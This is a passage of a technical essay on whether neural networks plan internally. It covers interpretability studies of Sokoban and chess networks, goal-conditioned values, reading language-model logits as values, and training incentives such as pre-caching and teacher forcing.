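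The researchers tested whether this pattern was a coincidence. Making the network take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. They also stopped the player just before a cycle and held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the player then made the same moves it had originally made after the cycle for at least 30 steps. When they retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, the network used it in place of many of the steps in cycles. Pacing therefore mostly gives the network more time to compute. Training would favour it because a few wasted steps reduce the reward far less than a push that ruins the level.

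Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious than Bush and colleagues about calling this process search. They reserved the word for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

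### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

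Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

The kernels between these channels show how the network builds a route. Suppose a box stands in a corridor with a target six squares to its right. In a simplified version of the process, the network first marks "push right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. In each round, one kernel then extends the marks near the box one square to the right, and another extends the marks near the target one square to the left. All six squares, from the box's own to the one before the target, are marked after two rounds, while working from the box alone would take five.

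Other kernels make a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it. Walls contribute negative numbers, which the same kernels pass back along the route. This erases the dead end and lets another route grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan faded next to a negative square. Making the negative number positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. When two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

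A kernel that moves "push right" one square to the right encodes the Sokoban rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. The negative numbers encode the rule that boxes cannot enter walls. These kernels therefore contain part of an environment model, although nobody supplied one and training did not directly require one. The model is part of the same weights that build the routes, not a separate component that could take any board and action and return the next board.

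The path channels also resemble a value function in that they score how promising a push is from a given square, but the scores do not measure expected reward. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues loaded the network's memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It normally takes short routes because they connect sooner, so it does not need to compare lengths.

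Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network develops several partial routes, removes those that hit obstacles and keeps the strongest. This process meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning but not the 2024 study's stricter definition of search, because the network does not compare the predicted rewards of whole plans. The process is also much less systematic than AlphaZero's tree search.

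The account also helped the researchers fix a failure. After they replaced its output stage, the DRC could play on larger boards, but it failed on zigzag levels measuring 16 by 16 or more, however much computation time it had, because the marks in its path channels faded with distance. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 by 25.

Four other DRCs, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and kernels. Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, including what determines when it leaves one box to move another.

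### Look-ahead in a single forward pass

A DRC can return to its plan at every step, but Leela, the chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project, chooses its move in one forward pass. Leela is a transformer, like most language models. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, with its usual tree search switched off. The network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

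Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must capture it, and then checkmates with a rook on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, which is the third move counting both sides.

They looked for signs of that third move by running Leela on a slightly altered board and copying the activations from one square into a run on the original board. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, so this drop would lower a 50% chance to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, copying activations at the most sensitive other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on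 average.

Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first move. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

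A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. But the study followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it did not show that Leela compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play and found some evidence that Leela compared the lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probe accuracy was low by the seventh. The effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle, for example whether checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out that Leela was using sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

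Leela may not play a good line even when it finds one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer ranked highest. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right answer but the final output was wrong. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

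Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in the puzzles it got wrong. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy in these puzzles, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from a preference for safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. In these positions, a learned preference had overridden a line the network had already found, so finding a plan inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

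### What carries over to language models

According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's developers trained this version on the results of tree searches by an earlier network, so it may have learned a compressed form of that search. The Sokoban networks learned from rewards alone, which makes them clearer evidence that planning can arise from model-free training.

Knowing how a network was trained is therefore not enough to tell how it works when it runs. The agent with stored values at the fork and the Sokoban network were both trained with model-free methods, but only the Sokoban network builds and revises routes using a partial model of its world. A theorem covered in the next section gives a more general reason to expect capable agents to learn such models. A language model could thus plan without a built-in search or environment model, but the lack of these is not evidence that it does.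 The Sokoban results also depend on conditions that language models do not share.

The DRC is recurrent, so it carries its plan from move to move and keeps refining it, even while the player paces. A language model can reuse activations from earlier positions, but it can feed the result of a late layer back into its early layers only through the text it writes. Recurrence may not be essential for planning, since Leela looks ahead without it, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. But Leela's look-ahead weakens after a few moves, whereas the DRC's plans extend for dozens of steps.

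The DRC also benefits from a memory laid out like the board, a grid structure that language lacks. A push affects only nearby squares, so the same small kernel can extend a route anywhere on the board. When Guez and colleagues tested a recurrent network without this layout, it solved only 74% of the test levels.

The training was also narrow and repetitive. Sokoban has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear score. Guez and colleagues limited each attempt to 120 steps, so a billion steps amount to at least eight million attempts, or about nine for each of their 900,000 training levels. Language models train on many kinds of text, and no single planning problem dominates their training. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

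Leela is the closer comparison to language models because it is a transformer, but it has an advantage they lack. The square where its third move will land is already part of the input, so Leela can store information about the move there. When a language model chooses a word, the positions of later words do not exist yet, so it must store any plan for them at a token already in the text.

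## How learned values can carry a goal

A system can pursue a distant outcome without storing a plan if it has learned how likely each action is to lead to that outcome. It then only has to compare those likelihoods. The agent with stored values at the fork worked this way, but its values were for a single goal, collecting the most reward. A goal-conditioned value function takes the goal as an extra input. Its output, Q(s, a, g), estimates how likely the agent is to reach goal g if it takes action a in state s.

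### One set of values for many goals

Suppose the agent at the fork has learned a separate value for reaching each place. With a discount of 0.9 per step, it holds these numbers:

| Goal | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Point B | 0.81 | 0 |
| Left reward | 0.729 | 0 |
| Right reward | 0 | 0.9 |

Each number is the chance of arriving, which is 1 or 0 here, reduced for every step the trip takes. The agent turns toward whichever reward is the goal. Switching goals takes no new learning or simulation, because the agent compares the numbers in a different row.

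An agent with goal-conditioned values can pass the revaluation test from the lever experiments, because a rat with such values could stop pressing for pellets as soon as it no longer wanted them. The agent still fails in the case of the wall beyond B, as does an agent with a successor representation, which stores nearly the same numbers.

In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table and can generalise to goals similar to those it was trained on. Temporal-difference learning works much as before, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent can also learn more from each piece of experience, since a walk to the left reward is also an example of how to reach A and B.

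For a language model, the goal can be part of the prompt. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), each text names a starting point and a target in a network of connected points, followed by a path between them. One of the training methods adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each possible next token, until they approximate Q-values. The model receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for stepping between unconnected points. Because the model reads the target as part of its input, the same next step can have different values for different targets.

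### Chess from predicted values alone

Chess shows how well choosing actions by their learned values can work, although the goal in chess never changes. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion examples. It then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the board and the move.

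A surrounding program chooses a move by running the network once for each legal move and playing the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. A position with 30 legal moves takes 30 forward passes. The program never generates the opponent's replies.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value-only transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
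| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds the whole sequence of moves. The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, although it chose each move separately and carried over no plan from the previous one. Memorised answers cannot explain the result, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

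The transformer reached a rating of only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable. A chess master who looked at the games thought the transformer made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more severely than people do. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the transformer was bad at finishing games from winning positions.

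That last weakness comes directly from relying on values. In one game, the transformer could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Both options had a winning chance of 100%, so the values didn't favor the faster one. The transformer might have kept switching between winning ideas from move to move without making progress. A value that shrank with delay would have separated the options. With a discount of 0.99 per move, for example, the mate in three would be worth 0.970 and the mate in five 0.951. The researchers instead had Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%, so search contributed slightly to the Lichess ratings.

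The transformer also could not avoid draws by repetition, because its input contained the current board and almost nothing of the game's history. The researchers had to add a rule that lowered the value of any move that would produce the same position for the third time.

A value can nonetheless depend on details that matter only several moves later. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position in which a network from the Leela Chess Zero project pushes a pawn to trap White's rook. The network chooses this plan when White has a pawn on a certain square, but not when that pawn is missing.

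"Value-guided" describes how these programs choose a move, not how the network arrives at the values. Stockfish produced the training values by searching, so the transformer learned a compressed version of what search finds. The transformer might also look ahead within a forward pass, as Leela does. With the total number of parameters held fixed, a 16-layer network solved 81.3% of a smaller puzzle set, compared with 54.7% for a two-layer network. This would fit a calculation that proceeds layer by layer, but four layers did worse than two, and extra depth can help for many other reasons.

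### How predicting an outcome gives it a value

In the chess example, the value of a move is the probability of a later event. A system that predicts events well therefore has much of what it needs to choose actions. The link follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an action a in state s when we know that outcome g will occur:

p(a | s, g) = p(a | s) · p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

The term p(a | s) is the probability of the action before conditioning on the outcome. The term p(g | s, a) is the probability of the outcome after that action, and it serves as the goal-conditioned value. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

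Take the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is ...". Suppose that the next two words are always an article and a noun, and that the noun is "accountant" with probability 0.7, "bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "clerk" with 0.1. Only "accountant" takes "an", so the right probability for "an" is 0.7 and the right probability for "a" is 0.3. Now require the noun to be "bookkeeper":

| Article | Probability before | Chance that "bookkeeper" follows | Product | Divided by 0.2 |
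|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 1 |
| "an" | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the probability moves to "a". The requirement concerned the noun, but it settled the word before it.

The correct probability of an article depends on which nouns are likely to come next, so any model that predicts articles accurately must somehow reflect those likely nouns. But it need not represent any noun when it writes the article. It could instead use a stored association, such as a rule that sentences about handling financial records continue with "an" seven times in ten. This rule gives the right probability, even though the nouns influenced it only through the training data. Telling whether a model uses such a rule or represents the noun in advance requires changing its internal representation of the noun and checking whether the article changes, which researchers have done with real models.

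Predicting how people reach an outcome also differs from choosing the best way to reach it, because a prediction conditioned on success still favours habits that are common in the data. Suppose that chess players in some position choose a common move 90% of the time and win 50% of those games, and choose a rare move 10% of the time and win 90% of those games. A player comparing values would pick the rare move. A predictor conditioned on a win would give the common move a probability of 83%, because 45% of all games (0.9 × 0.5) are wins with the common move and 9% (0.1 × 0.9) are wins with the rare one.

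Developers can use the probability of an outcome directly as a value. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024), for example, bases the value of a step in written reasoning on the probability that the reasoning will end in the correct answer. This is a goal-conditioned value whose goal is always a correct answer.

### Reading a language model's probabilities as values

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training moves the model towards answers they prefer while penalising it for moving too far from its original probabilities. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the model on these comparisons without a separate network to predict reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the log-probabilities of a model trained this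 way can be read as optimal values for individual tokens.

In their derivation, as before, each token is an action. Let r be the reward for a token, π_ref the model's probabilities before the preference training, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then satisfies three equations, in which s′ is the text with the new token added:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

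V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / β)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

The value of a finished text is 0. V is a "soft" maximum, which depends most on the best token but also on the alternatives. The last equation has the same form as the softmax, the standard step that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, so the logits play the role of Q.

For example, suppose texts that end in "bookkeeper" get a reward of 2, all others get 0, and β is 1. After "a", the noun is "bookkeeper" with probability 0.667 and "clerk" with probability 0.333, so the value there is log(0.667 × e² + 0.333) = 1.66. Only "accountant" can follow "an", so the value there is 0.

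| Article | Original probability | Value of the text so far | Q | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.30 | 1.66 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| "an" | 0.70 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.31 |

The article gets no reward, but "a" becomes more than twice as probable because it allows the rewarded noun. Before the article, the value was log(0.3 × e^1.66 + 0.7) = 0.82, and choosing "a" raised it to 1.66. This gain of 0.84 equals the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of "a". Comparing the two models' probabilities for each token therefore shows how much that token improved the prospects of a good answer.

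Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that had learned to summarise Reddit posts. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The ratio of new to old probabilities changed mainly at the tokens that contained these errors, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This result is encouraging but rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

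They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. According to the theory, this amounts to searching for high reward. When the search kept five partial texts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to the human-approved ones 10 to 15% more often. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and less successful, so the values were useful, but search could select texts that they overrated.

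The derivation assumes that adding a token has a fully predictable effect, that the compared answers start from the same prompt, and that people's choices follow a standard formula based on total reward. A real model also only approximates the optimum. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that even without preference training, every language model is the optimal soft value function for some reward. Given any set of logits, one can work backwards to a reward that would make them optimal. This also holds for a network with random weights, though nobody would recognise its reward as a goal.

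### Look-ahead in an ideal next-token predictor

The same equations apply to ordinary next-token prediction. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compared a next-token predictor with an energy-based model, which gives a score to each complete text and makes texts with higher scores more probable. They proved that each type can be converted exactly into the other. If r(s, a) is a token's contribution to the score of the whole text, the matching next-token score is

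q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, a)

V(s′) supplies the look-ahead because it sums over everything that might follow. In the sentence about financial records, if the score of each complete text is the log of its probability, and the whole score is added at the noun, then the value after "an" is log 0.7 and the value after "a" is log(0.2 + 0.1) = log 0.3. The softmax turns these back into 0.7 and 0.3, so even the ordinary probability of an article has the form of a value.

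Directly computing the conversion from whole-text scores takes an enormous amount of computation, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Training on examples avoids this calculation. Blondel and colleagues showed that the best possible next-token predictor and the best possible whole-text scorer assign the same probabilities. In tests with tiny vocabularies and short texts, both types of model reached almost the same loss.

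The proof of equal power works in "function space", where a model can store a separate number for every context and token. It doesn't account for the limits of real networks or for training that stops short of the optimum. For imperfect models, Blondel and colleagues bound the difference between the two distributions by 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length. With 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 10 on a logarithmic scale, so the distributions could still differ greatly. They also stress that next-token prediction is the harder task, because the model must score the current token and implicitly work out the value of all possible continuations from only the text so far.

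According to a plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a perfect next-word predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" is needed because the equations relate a model's outputs to one another and hold however the network computes them. A search program, a network that represents later nouns, and a table of stored frequencies could all give "an" a probability of 0.7, and the same value equation would describe all three.

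The equations also don't identify any part of the network that holds the value. Adding 5 to every logit raises V by 5 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine the values. We can calculate V from the logits after the model has run, but the model may never use that number to choose anything. A separate value representation would be a quantity in the activations that tracks how well things are likely to go and changes the output when an experimenter alters it. Finding one requires measurements inside the model.

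Developers who want explicit values from a language model usually have to add something to it. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that learning values is very different from predicting the next token, and that earlier methods therefore attached extra outputs with new weights to the model.

### A value function that guides a model from outside

In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained a small network, separate from the language model, to estimate goal-conditioned values. They used its estimates to guide GPT-4, whose weights they could not change. The network evaluates strategies rather than individual words. In a conversation, for example, the state s is a summary of what has happened, the action a is a proposed approach, such as appealing to a charity's credibility, and the goal g is a possible later situation, such as the listener agreeing to donate.

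The training data came from weaker language models attempting each task. For each step, the researchers recorded the situation, the strategy and the next situation, then picked a random later point in the same attempt as the goal. This let the network learn how likely a strategy was to lead to a given outcome, even from attempts that failed at the overall task. A language model converted the summaries and strategies into lists of numbers, so the value network needed only two hidden layers.

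In use, GPT-4 first proposes a strategy and describes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow. The value network returns a probability for each, and GPT-4 may then revise its strategy. In one conversation with a sceptical donor, GPT-4 first proposed talking about the charity's achievements. The network estimated a 58% chance that the donor would remain unconvinced and an 11% chance that they would become interested. GPT-4 then switched to addressing the scepticism with financial reports and third-party endorsements.

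Hong and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, on persuading a simulated donor to give up to $2, and on Avalon, a game of hidden roles and deception. They ran 100 tests for each task:

| Method | Shopping requests fully met | Avalon games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| GPT-4 with tree search, 30 simulations | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
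| Task-specific search, 30 simulations | 48% | 42% | $0.74 |
| GPT-4 with goal-conditioned values | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |
| Same, with one overall value and no goals | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Same, choosing among five strategies without revision | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |

The five-point lead over the specialised Avalon search could be chance, since it comes from only 100 games, but the gain over plain GPT-4 is far too large for that. The method took about 6 seconds per decision in Avalon, compared with 62 for the specialised search. Some competing methods used smaller language models, which makes those comparisons less even, but the last two rows used the same model. GPT-4 improved a great deal with separate estimates for several outcomes and a chance to revise, but hardly at all with a single estimate of success.

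The whole system does a little more than compare stored values. GPT-4 generates outcomes that a strategy might lead to, and the value network estimates how likely each one is without simulating the steps in between. The method therefore depends on GPT-4 generating the outcomes that matter, and Hong and colleagues warn that it may not do so in unfamiliar fields such as medical diagnosis. Each task also needed its own value network. The results show that goal-conditioned values can replace much of the search, but they are not evidence that GPT-4 computes similar values internally, because these values come from a separate network.

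### Whether reaching many goals requires a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that values and environment models cannot be wholly separate in an agent that is competent at enough goals. Such an agent's choices alone are enough to recover the probabilities with which its actions change the environment.

The proof gives the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose that a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and the agent must pull it ten times. One goal is for the door to open more than r times, and the other is for it to open at most r times. When r is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. An agent that always picks the better goal will therefore switch goals when r goes from 6 to 7. The proof sets up the goals so that the agent's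 actions reveal which one it is pursuing, so an observer can infer from the switch that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time. A hundred pulls would narrow the range to about one percentage point.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of a change and P̂ the one recovered from the agent's choices, then

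|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the lever, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. Even from an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal one, one can estimate the probability to within 0.09. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the model one can recover from it.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and no hidden information, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is concerned only with the next step, its choices need not reveal any of these probabilities. Such an agent can know that pulling the lever is the best way to open the door without knowing whether it works 70% or 90% of the time.

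They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to cases with hidden information and randomness.

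This result is more informative than the identity that makes every language model optimal for some reward. As Richens and colleagues note, one can also fit beliefs and a goal to an agent that acts at random, but this reveals nothing about the world. Their theorem shows that facts about the real environment can be recovered from an agent's success at real goals.

The goal-conditioned values at the fork show fairly clearly that an agent's values can contain a map without the agent using it as a model. For a left turn, the agent holds 0.9 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.729 for the left reward. Anyone who knows the discount can work out that A is one step away, B two and the reward three. After meeting the wall, the agent has learned that B no longer leads to the reward, and its other values still imply that the left path runs through B. Combining these facts would show that it should turn right, but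 the agent only compares the two values for its current goal, so it turns left.

The theorem therefore rules out an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long goals while its policy contains no information about how its environment works. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. An agent that consults learned values computes something different from one that runs a model, even when both contain the same information.

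The theorem does not apply directly to language models at the level of tokens. There, the environment model is trivial, and the theorem requires that an agent be able to return to earlier states, which is impossible because the text only gets longer. The theorem is more relevant to a language model that acts as an agent, using software or dealing with people, because its actions then have uncertain effects. If such an agent can reliably achieve many goals that take a long series of actions, we would expect its policy to contain information about how websites, programs or users respond.

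Even then, the term "world model" may suggest too much. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for systems as different as video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues mean only the probabilities of one state following another, in whatever form the policy holds them. An observer's ability to extract these probabilities from an agent's choices doesn't mean that the agent can use them to run a simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as proof that general agents need world models, but it still trains a language model specifically to predict how an agent's environment will respond.

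## Whether training and architecture favour internal planning

A perfect next-token predictor behaves as if it had looked ahead. Real training has to produce that behaviour in a network of limited size, through many small changes to its weights, while scoring predictions one token at a time. Whether this rewards planning depends on how the score for one token can affect the computation done at an earlier token.

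### How later words can reward earlier work

During training, a language model reads a passage and predicts the next token at every position. The training program adds up the losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ from all the positions and uses gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Later positions can read activations from earlier ones, so the computation at position i affects the loss there and at every position after it. Its share of the update is proportional to

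−∇ᵢ(ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ)

Suppose a story introduces a character called Maria. Working out at the name that "she" is the likely pronoun helps a model predict the pronoun twenty tokens later, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. Training reinforces that computation because it lowers the loss on the pronoun.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, described two ways a model's activations could come to contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this also turns out to be useful for later ones.

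To separate the two, they used myopic training, which removes every term after ℓᵢ from the update. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training doesn't reward it for making them useful later. If it does much worse than a normally trained model, pre-caching must matter for the task.

The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Ten sines are too much for one layer to compute at once, but the network can compute each sine when the number arrives and add up the stored results later. With the switch on 30% of the time, normal training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes found the sines in the normally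 trained network after its first layer. The network stored them even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of them were never needed.

Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web text:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to activations from earlier positions | 5.33 |

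The gap of 0.12 means that the normal model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on a typical prediction. The myopic model still got most of the benefit of reading earlier text, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Another model, which read the normal model's stored activations but was trained only to predict the next token, had a loss of 3.26. Normal GPT-2 therefore gives up very little accuracy on the next token to improve its predictions of later ones.

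Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size. They concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models. Later experiments on planned words also find stronger effects in larger models. However, the Pythia models had already been trained normally before myopic training began, so some of the growing gap may reflect how much the larger ones had to unlearn.

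Factors other than size also matter. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a gap of 0.76, between losses of 2.53 and 3.29. Their version of myopic training is stricter because it also stops later losses from adjusting the weights that prepare a position's activations for use at other positions, which may explain part of the difference. Probes for grammar worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

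Rofin and colleagues also identified a third route, which arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at one position, the network may also compute it at others where it has no immediate use. Weight sharing and pre-caching together explained why a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello tracked squares that had no bearing on the next move.

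Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, the features that mainly affect later predictions should be the most useful for reading future tokens from the activations. These features were less useful than the others for reading tokens up to five ahead. They take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

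A representation can be both a breadcrumb and a plan, although that conclusion treats the two as alternatives. In the sentence about financial records, a model that represents "accountant" in order to choose "an" gets an immediate reward, so the representation would count as a breadcrumb as well as a plan for a later word. Pre-caching often involves no plan. A model may store which token came before the current one so that it can look up a repeated phrase later, without representing any future word. Myopic training removes the incentive for plans that have no effect until later, but it keeps the incentive for plans that affect the next token.

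### When training hides the step that needs a plan

Training favours preparing for later words only if the preparation makes those words easier to predict. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that standard training can remove this benefit in the tasks where planning matters most.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned that a language model trained with teacher forcing may never learn to plan. In teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a passage from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. An older criticism is that after training, language models have to build on their own mistakes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains an error 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model that makes such errors may still have learned a good plan and merely fail to carry it out.

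They demonstrate this with a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of connections, a start and a goal, and must write the path between them. For example, if the connections are 30→5, 7→41, 8→19, 7→12, 12→30 and 41→8, the start is 7 and the goal is 19, then the answer is 7, 41, 8, 19.

| Correct answer so far | Next point | How to find it |
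|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | Trace back from 19 to 8, then to 41 |
| 7, 41 | 8 | Follow the only connection out of 41 |
| 7, 41, 8 | 19 | Follow the only connection out of 8 |

Only the choice of 41 needs any look-ahead, because once training reveals it, a simple look-up gives the rest. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that has learned the cheat can predict 8 and 19 perfectly without planning them, so training on those two numbers no longer rewards any work done before 41.

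That leaves the first choice as the only source of learning, and it is a poor one. Tracing the path backwards takes several operations in a row, and if any of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. If a network had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would lower the loss. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but getting only some of the operations right would not lower the loss.

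Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on up to 200,000 examples: a small transformer, the largest GPT-2 model they used, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked the right path about as often as chance, which is 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

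Two changes to the training show that the networks can solve the task. When the researchers wrote the answer backwards, as 19, 8, 41, 7, every step became a look-up and even the small models learned it. When they instead replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens, the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. This was often too hard to learn, but the models succeeded on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the points nearest the goal first.

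Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A model might learn to write a resolution that follows from the backstory, but never learn to plan that backstory when it introduces the conflict. They did not test this. The star graph is also an extreme case, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a textbook adversarial example for next-token learning. In ordinary text, an early word often gives only a partial clue to later ones, so a model can still benefit from preparing for them.

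### How far changes in training help

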